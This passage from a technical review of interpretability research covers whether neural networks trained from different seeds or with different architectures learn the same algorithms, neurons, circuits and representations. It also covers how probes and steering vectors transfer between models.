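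Chughtai and colleagues trained this network with 50 seeds. The runs most often learned the ±1 family and the standard family. Some learned a second 4 × 4 family or one of two 5 × 5 families, but none learned the 6 × 6 family. In the run they studied most closely, they replaced the activity of the relevant neurons with the matrices that the algorithm predicts. The network's error fell by 70 percent, which is good evidence that they understood those neurons.

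*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found a different algorithm in networks trained on the same problem. According to the paper, the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset might contain the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. A network can identify the answer by combining several such groupings, without multiplying matrices.

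Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* how the two accounts fit together. The networks learn a small set of vectors that the matrices only reorder. The standard family has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each matrix reorders them the same way its rearrangement reorders the five objects. Knowing where a matrix sends one of the vectors is therefore the same as knowing which coset the rearrangement belongs to.

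They tested their explanation by using it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. Their explanation may still be incomplete for the other 55 percent of networks.

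Which family a network learns may also vary less than the 50 seeds suggest. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated from the task alone which families a network could use to solve it. The two 4 × 4 families tie as the smallest, and the network learned the same one in all 20 ordinary runs, even when the other was stronger in the starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues counted every family that contributed even slightly to the output, which may explain part of the difference. In eight of the 20 runs, the learned family accounted for only 33 to 58 percent of the final embedding (the vectors for the inputs).

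Random starting weights give each of the two families about 13 percent of the embedding. When Jeong and colleagues raised the losing family's share to 15 percent, it won in three of ten runs, and at 18 percent it won in all ten. Starting weights can therefore change the outcome, but ordinary random ones probably don't differ enough to do so. Nobody knows why one family has the advantage. The families are the same size, but no renaming of the rearrangements turns one into the other, so they are not interchangeable the way two heads in a layer are.

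### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms for it in very similar networks. Both place the numbers at equal intervals around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, and attention can help it do so.

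The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

1. If 0 is at (1, 0), then 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1).
2. Their average is (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees.
3. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1.

Sometimes the average points the opposite way, at 195 degrees, but doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the center, like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily.

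The weakness of the pizza algorithm is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to its center, where there is no direction to double. If α, β and γ are the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c, the scores are:

clock score = cos(α + β − γ)

pizza score = |cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

| Inputs | Correct answer | Its clock score | Its pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
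| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A pair that is opposite on one circle can be close together on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks for addition modulo 59 was 32.8 percent accurate when they kept only one circle and 91.4 percent accurate when they kept three.

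Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza depended largely on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting that ran from uniform attention, which gives every position equal weight, to ordinary attention. Networks near the uniform end mostly learned the pizza and networks near the ordinary end mostly learned the clock, with an abrupt change between the two. In wider networks, this change happened closer to the ordinary end.

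The choice of circles is closer to random. With a prime modulus such as 59, multiplying every number by a constant turns one circle into another without changing the rules of addition, so no circle is better than the rest. If two runs each picked three of the 29 circles at random, they would have none in common 71 percent of the time, yet they could still use the same algorithm.

### One algorithm or two?

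McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The networks' method is similar but less exact. Each circle gives high scores to a group of candidates near the right answer on that circle, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

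The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in several architectures. The theory assumes that each neuron works with a single circle, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this specialization in a network with 1,024 neurons trained on addition modulo 15.

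This is a real similarity, but some of the agreement comes from describing the networks more abstractly. McCracken and colleagues say that their description allows different ways of computing each step. Predicting whether a network will struggle with opposite numbers still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that networks don't naturally learn the clock at all. They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and examined the combined input to each group. In both the clock and the pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published, this input formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the input's shape was also nearly the same with uniform attention as with ordinary attention.

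A fourth architecture receives the two numbers side by side instead of combining them first. It learned a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put both in one class.

The evidence from hidden neurons weakens the case for two algorithms, but the outputs of the two published models did differ. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the distance between the inputs. The value was 0.17 for the pizza model and 0.85 for the clock model. Two networks can evidently have the same geometry in one layer and still differ in how reliably they handle particular inputs.

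Both sides also concentrate on networks that arrange numbers in circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this arrangement a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues among the evidence. But by Zhong and colleagues' strict standard, only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of their deeper ones had circular embeddings. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

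### The few neurons that recur

At the level of components, Gurnee and colleagues gave universality the best chance they could. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, recording every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the most similar neuron anywhere in each of the others:

excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons

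They averaged this over the other four models and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. The second term corrects for matches that arise by chance.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 percent, passed the threshold. The share was similar in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2 percent. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is clearly the right one, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

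Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Some respond to a particular letter, others to a comma in the previous token, medical text or the position in the document. A neuron's closest match in another model tended to be at a similar depth.

Gurnee and colleagues found more recurring roles by examining the neurons' weights. Many neurons in late layers raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as single-digit numbers. Those that lower probabilities are typically in later layers than those that raise them. Other neurons push an attention head to attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off.

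*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 percent were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them clearly made predictions worse, and those in the first layer had an especially large effect on the output.

Models can contain the same information even when they have a low share of universal neurons. Suppose a neuron in one model responds only to medical text, while another model spreads the same signal evenly over ten neurons. If each of the ten also carries nine unrelated signals of equal strength, each one's correlation with the original neuron is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. None of the ten would count as a match, although the second model could recover the signal perfectly by combining them.

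### Do representations converge?

Comparing whole patterns of activity avoids this problem. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

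The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from pictures paired with captions. The paper compares vision models given the pictures with language models given the captions, to test whether items that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. One measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbors in each model and counts how many the two models share. If the models agree and a picture of a harbor is close to pictures of boats and beaches, its caption should be close to the captions of those pictures. Better language models agreed more with the vision models.

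Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. The first affects CKA, which compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs. In a very wide model, random activations make every input similar only to itself. Two unrelated wide models therefore produce nearly the same table of similarities. For n inputs and activations made of d independent random numbers, the expected score is roughly:

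chance CKA ≈ d/(d + n)

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for activations of 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for activations of 8,192. Real activations are less random, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width. Comparisons between runs need the same caution, including Bali and colleagues' finding that the residual stream is more consistent than the heads. The nearest-neighbor measure hardly has this problem, because its chance level with ten neighbors and 1,024 items is 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, at any width.

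The second problem is comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that only 5 percent of the comparisons exceed as the new zero:

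corrected score = (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
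|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (fit after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models still agree more about which items are neighbors, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the distances between those neighbors or about the overall arrangement. The researchers found the same pattern with video. They call their weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

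*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also limits the trend to shared neighbors, and adds that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging to. Models could arrange the same pictures similarly because of the structure of the world or because they had similar training data.

These comparisons don't show where in a network the information is, because a researcher can pick the best layer in each model. Their results resemble those from the scans of association cortex, in which people's maps differed but the geometry of their representations was similar.

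### Comparing algorithms through representations

Sun and Toneva use representations to test whether two models follow the same algorithm, without first working out what it is. Since they count two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks fit both, their test, called congruity, compares altered versions of the models:

1. Make two versions of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task.
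2. Check whether a version of the first model is closer to its twin than to a version of the second model.
3. Do the same starting from the second model.
4. Repeat with new versions, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of trials in which the twin was closer.

congruity = 1 − |f₁ + f₂ − 1|

If the models use the same algorithm, the twin should be closer about half the time, so f₁ and f₂ are both 0.5 and congruity is 1. If the twin is always closer, congruity is 0.

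Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. Six programs checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each program, all at least 96 percent accurate. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the test can also detect partial similarity.

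On the task about John and Mary, the test separated the GPT-2 and Pythia families on average, but two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Researchers can use the test without first explaining how a circuit works, but they must already know which components belong to it, because they have to leave those components unchanged.

The main theoretical result connects the difference between two models' representations, d, with the distance between their interpretations, D. Under several technical assumptions:

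(d − e)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + e + 2w + k₁ + k₂

Here e covers differences between the models' outputs and imperfections in their representations. L is how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representations, and w is how much about the circuit the representations don't capture. The terms k₁ and k₂ are the largest differences between two networks that fit the same interpretation.

If d is 0.9, e is 0.1 and L is 1, the interpretations must be at least 0.4 apart. A large difference in representations can therefore show that two models use different algorithms. It is harder to infer from similar representations that they use the same one. A vague interpretation fits many different networks, which makes k₁ and k₂ large, so even identical representations would not show that D is small. The abstract account of modular addition has the same problem, because it gains its generality by allowing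 very different implementations.

### Where the evidence for convergence is strongest

The evidence is strongest that models share information about which inputs are similar. This agreement holds across architectures, and even between pictures and text, after correcting for chance. But it is also the least demanding kind of agreement, since models can represent inputs in the same way and still process them differently. Clock and pizza networks, for example, place numbers on the same kind of circle but use different algorithms.

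The evidence that models share algorithms is detailed but narrow. Small networks reliably find solutions from one mathematical family when the task has a lot of structure, although researchers still disagree about how to describe those solutions. Language models can solve a task in more ways, and GPT-2 and Pythia solve even the simple task about John and Mary differently. The evidence of sharing is weakest for individual neurons, because very few have a close counterpart in another model, even when only the seed differs.

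## How redundancy and method affect where a circuit seems to be

Two training runs can produce the same circuit in the same layers and still give different results when researchers look for it. A backup component may hide a head's importance in one run but not in the other, or the search may pick out different parts of the circuit each time. Before concluding that the circuit's location differs between runs, researchers need to know how much their results vary for a single trained model.

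### What a backup hides

The damage from ablating a component equals the component's contribution only if the rest of the model carries on as before. Suppose two runs each have a head that adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer (the score that the model converts to a probability). In run A, a later head adds nothing while the main head works, but adds 1.7 when the main head is missing. (The runs are invented.)

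| | Run A, with a backup | Run B, without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Main head's contribution in the intact model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss after removing the main head | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Loss after removing the backup | 0 | – |
| Loss after removing both | 2.0 | – |

A researcher who lists every head whose removal worsens performance by at least 0.5 will find the main head in run B but miss it in run A, although it has the same function and location in both runs.

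The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the model's circuit for indirect object identification, the task about John and Mary. Name mover heads copy the right name into the answer. Backup name mover heads normally don't, but they start to when researchers remove the ordinary ones.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well these backups work. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, or 11 percent, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Even though every head in such a circuit has a fixed place, the damage may depend more on how many heads are missing than on which ones, much as in Lashley's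 mass action. Unlike Lashley's rats, the model doesn't need to relearn anything, because the backups respond immediately.

A completely inactive backup and a useless head look the same in the intact model, because removing either has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect on the output twice:

growth = effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

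Ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. For the best standard method that examines only the intact model, the figure was 67 percent.

### Self-repair in other language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so measuring only the final drop would have captured less than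 a third of the layer's contribution.

The researchers who found the backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout had caused them. Dropout switches off random units during training, which might encourage redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found similar backup behavior in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined self-repair as:

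self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's own contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or neuron could compensate. The cause there is layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its answer. If removing a head shrinks the stream from a length of 10 to 9.8, normalization scales up what remains by about 2 percent. A logit of 15 then gains about 0.3, although no component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30 percent of self-repair.

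Some of the remaining apparent repair may not involve backup heads either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that it often comes from opposition between heads that already exists in the intact model. If one head pushes an answer up and another pushes it down in response, removing the first also reduces the second's downward push. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped opposing the answer.

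McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda, and Gong and colleagues all studied trained models without retraining them, so it is unclear whether another run would have the same backups. If the backups differ, ablation could make the main circuit seem to be in a different place. This could also affect Xu's ablations, because a head that seems unnecessary in one run may have a backup in that run.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

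Even without backups, several descriptions of a circuit can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, for example:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

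Both formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. If a and b are both 1, the first formula's two intermediate values are 1, while the second's are 0. It might therefore be possible to tell which formula a network uses by examining its neurons.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran its possible subnetworks separately and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

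They also took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicts. They found 159 assignments of values to neurons that passed perfectly, including at least one for each formula.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit can produce another working circuit, so many of the 85 probably overlap. But the problem remains under stricter counting. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of various sizes, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one valid assignment, while none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

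As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks were trained to compute more logical functions at once, up to about four. A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers. On simpler tasks, networks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with a unique circuit.

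These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which have very wide layers but also perform many tasks.

### Different circuits that work the same way

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ambiguity in five Pythia models. Each model received five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, with four levels of frequency and a control mixture. For each of these five conditions, they drew three new samples of words and searched for a circuit with each sample, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

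The search method ACDC tests the connections between attention heads and MLP layers one at a time and drops any whose removal barely changes the output. If either of two routes would be enough to produce that output, a small difference in the examples can determine which one ACDC keeps.

The table compares the circuits by overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The last column shows a circuit's accuracy on another sample of equally common words, relative to its accuracy on its own sample.

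| Model | Overlap, same word frequency | Overlap, different word frequencies | Relative accuracy on another sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.02 |

In the largest model, two searches under the same conditions produced equally accurate circuits, but both searches found only 39 percent of the connections that either found. A 39 percent overlap between circuits from two different training runs would therefore not be evidence that the runs differ.

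The main parts of the circuit were much more stable than these figures suggest. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads with an induction head's typical attention pattern had connections that appeared at every word frequency. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Most of the differences were in less essential connections, so a claim about where an induction head is located is safer than a claim about the whole circuit.

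Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with its state from a sequence of rarer or more common words. In the four larger models, this changed the output to the other sequence's answer at least 94 percent of the time, and equally often whether or not the word frequencies matched. In Pythia 1.4B, however, circuits extracted using rarer words were 92 percent accurate on more common words, while circuits extracted using common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits found with rarer words.

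To check whether these tests could detect two separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a real difference, at least in small models with two clearly separate mechanisms.

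### Similar circuits for unrelated tasks

Two circuits can also be in similar places but use different mechanisms. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of components that seemed to matter most. They repeated this for individual neurons in the MLP layers.

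| | Heads and whole MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but barely task-specific. For instance, removing the circuit for addition might damage a model's answers to science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred across examples.

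These figures come from one method of estimating importance. When Li and Subramani used a second method, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, which is lower than the 0.56 overlap between the first method's circuits for two different tasks. Two teams could therefore report different locations for the same mechanism in the same model because they used different methods.

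MLP layers are a particular problem when comparing circuits by location, because each layer has only one MLP, which is in the same place in every run. In the two Gemma models that Li and Subramani studied, MLP layers made up more than 93 percent of the first method's circuits. If two runs of a 26-layer model each give a circuit of 23 MLP layers, the overlap is at least 0.77 even if the runs work in completely different ways.

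### Which seed changed

Sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into features, add another source of variation because their own training also starts from random weights. Each autoencoder learns a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that these features depend heavily on the autoencoder's seed. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data from the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds.

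The language model was identical each time, so all of the disagreement came from the autoencoders. The unmatched features may still be correct. One autoencoder might have a single feature for pets, while another has separate features for cats and dogs. So if a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two runs and only 30 percent of the features match, that doesn't show that the runs learned different things.

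Many papers describe a result as stable "across seeds" when only the analysis has changed. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein language models complete repeated stretches of amino acids. They kept the neurons that were "consistently selected as important across random seeds", and chose attention heads in a similar way, which left 149 of the 1,152 heads in one model and 102 of the 648 in the other. The repeated searches used different subsets of examples, but the models stayed the same. This is a sensible way to filter out components that a search picked by chance, but it doesn't show that the same heads would take on these roles if either model were retrained.

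| What the seed changes | What agreement across seeds shows |
|---|---|
| The examples used to find a circuit | The result doesn't depend on one sample of examples. |
| The starting weights of a sparse autoencoder | The features don't depend on one training of the tool. |
| The starting weights or data order of the language model | The result recurs when the model itself is trained again. |

### Controls for a claim about location

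Comparing two training runs requires repeating the circuit search within each run. If five searches put an induction head in layer 6 every time in one run and in layer 8 every time in the other, variation in the search is unlikely to explain the difference. If both layers turn up in both runs, it might. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that most of the searches find. Their own 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, roughly ten hours each, which helps explain why researchers often search only once.

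Researchers should also compare the circuit with random components from the same layers. Suppose removing two of the circuit's heads in layer 5 lowers accuracy by 20 points, while removing two random heads from the whole model lowers it by 3. If removing two random heads from layer 5 lowers it by 18 points, the 20-point drop mostly reflects the importance of the layer rather than of those two heads. Li and Subramani matched their random components by number and type, and Bayat Makou and colleagues matched their random circuits by number of connections, but neither study matched them by layer.

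Gong and colleagues used a stricter control to check that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, since a backup ranked above another head only 40 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

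The remaining control tests whether a circuit found under one condition works under another. Such tests should keep only the connections the search selected, but many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the circuit made of connections common to all five conditions, so an incomplete circuit could look almost complete.

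To compare training runs, researchers first have to match attention heads by what they do rather than by number. They can then remove the matched heads from each run and compare how much performance drops, both with the likely backup heads in place and with those removed too.

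## Which interpretability tools carry over from one model to another

Researchers usually build an interpretability tool for one model, such as a list of important attention heads, a probe, or a steering vector, which they add to the model's activations to change what it writes. Whether the tool works on another model depends mostly on how much it relies on circuits and features being in the same places in both models.

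| What someone reuses | What has to hold | Later checkpoint or fine-tune | New seed | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An address, such as layer 12, head 5, or a stored vector | The function is still in the same place and the same coordinates. | usually works | fails, though the layer is a useful first guess | fails |
| An address plus a learned map between the models | Both models represent the information, and a simple map connects their representations. | works, but often unnecessary | should work | often works for probes, less reliably for steering |
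| The procedure that found the component | The new model has such a component, and the procedure can recognize it. | works | works | works if the test texts and thresholds still suit the model |

In Trott's terms, a reused address requires two circuits to correspond in position, while a reused procedure requires only that they correspond in function.

### Reusing an address

A head's address (its layer and index) is most likely to carry over between late checkpoints of one run. Xu followed induction heads through further training on similar text, and they stayed about as selective as before. An address found early in training is less reliable because heads can still lose their function.

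Circuit components usually stay in the same places when a model is fine-tuned, but a list of them made on the base model may become incomplete, as it did for Llama-7B's box-tracking circuit. Stored vectors often still work too, because both models use the same coordinates. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that even sparse autoencoders usually transfer between a base model and its chat version.

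When a model is retrained with a new seed, the old head number is useless for finding a function, but the layer still narrows the search. If the function was in layer 6 of a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the search can start with the 36 heads in layers 5 to 7 instead of all 144. A stored vector may have the wrong length for a model with a different architecture. For example, the residual stream has 768 numbers in Pythia 160M and 1,024 in Pythia 410M.

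### Fitting a map between two models

A learned map translates the activations of one model into those of another. (For head numbers, the equivalent is a renumbering.) The usual method has four steps:

1. Run models A and B on the same texts. Record the residual stream at one layer of each, for example at the last token of every text.
2. Find the matrix M and constant c that best predict B's activations b from A's activations a, by minimizing ‖Ma + c − b‖² over all the texts, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights in M. This is ridge regression.
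3. To carry a steering vector δ from A to B, multiply it by M.
4. To carry a probe w, fit a second map N from B to A. Translate B's activations into A's coordinates and apply the old probe there, which is the same as using the probe Nᵀw in B.

The constant c cancels in step 3 because a steering vector is the difference between two activations. But the formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds c to the transferred vector, which pushes the model in the same extra direction whatever the vector is for.

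An invented example shows why the translation matters. Model A stores a review's sentiment (1 or −1) as its first number and the review's length (3 or −3) as its second. Model B stores sentiment plus length as its first number and length as its second. Model A's probe reads the first number and calls the review positive if that number is above zero.

| Review | Activation in A | Activation in B | A's probe used directly on B | Translated probe |
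|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, positive | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | 4, right | 1, right |
| Short, positive | (1, −3) | (−2, −3) | −2, wrong | 1, right |
| Long, negative | (−1, 3) | (2, 3) | 2, wrong | −1, right |
| Short, negative | (−1, −3) | (−4, −3) | −4, right | −1, right |

The untranslated probe classifies half the reviews correctly, no better than guessing, because in B it mostly measures length. The map from B to A subtracts the second number from the first, so the translated probe is (1, −1). It classifies all four reviews correctly.

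The other rule applies to the steering vector. In A, adding (2, 0) makes a negative review positive. The map sends this vector to (2, 0) in B, where adding it turns the long negative review (2, 3) into the long positive review (4, 3). Adding the translated probe instead would give (2, 3) + (1, −1) = (3, 2), which makes the sentiment positive but also reduces the length from 3 to 2. The two rules give the same direction only if the map is a rotation, possibly with a change of scale.

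### Model stitching

Model stitching tests a map between two models' activations on all of the model's behavior at once. The first layers of model A process a text, the map translates the resulting activations, and the later layers of model B finish the prediction. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched pairs of models from the same family. They picked the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with the smaller model's, and trained maps in both directions together so that each would roughly undo the other.

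| Small model to large model | Loss of the small model | Loss of the large model | Loss of the stitched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The stitched GPT-2 predicted text about as well as the small model alone, but the other two stitched models did worse than either of the models they were made from. Translating the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1 percent. The map therefore kept nearly all the information the small model used, but not always in a form the large model could use well.

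Single directions can transfer better than this. When Chen and colleagues transferred a probe from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M, it was about as accurate, averaged over eight datasets, as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Among those that make Gemma answer in a different European language, some worked about as well as the receiving model's own vectors, and the rest hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to do better.

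### Probes transfer more reliably than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the other two, for a total of 12 cases. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probes had. The transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and they did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

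Part of this gap comes from the scale, which shows little difference between good probes because the models' own probes were nearly perfect. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent and beat steering in nine cases. The maps also predicted activations much worse on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text, so better maps might have improved the steering.

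In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which texts are used to fit the map. They transferred three tools between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, covering up to 110 pairings of a source model with a receiving model. One tool makes a model refuse requests, another scores possible answers for correctness, and the third is a sentiment probe. For the first two, the table shows recovery, where 0 percent means the transferred tool works no better than no tool and 100 percent means it works as well as the receiving model's own.

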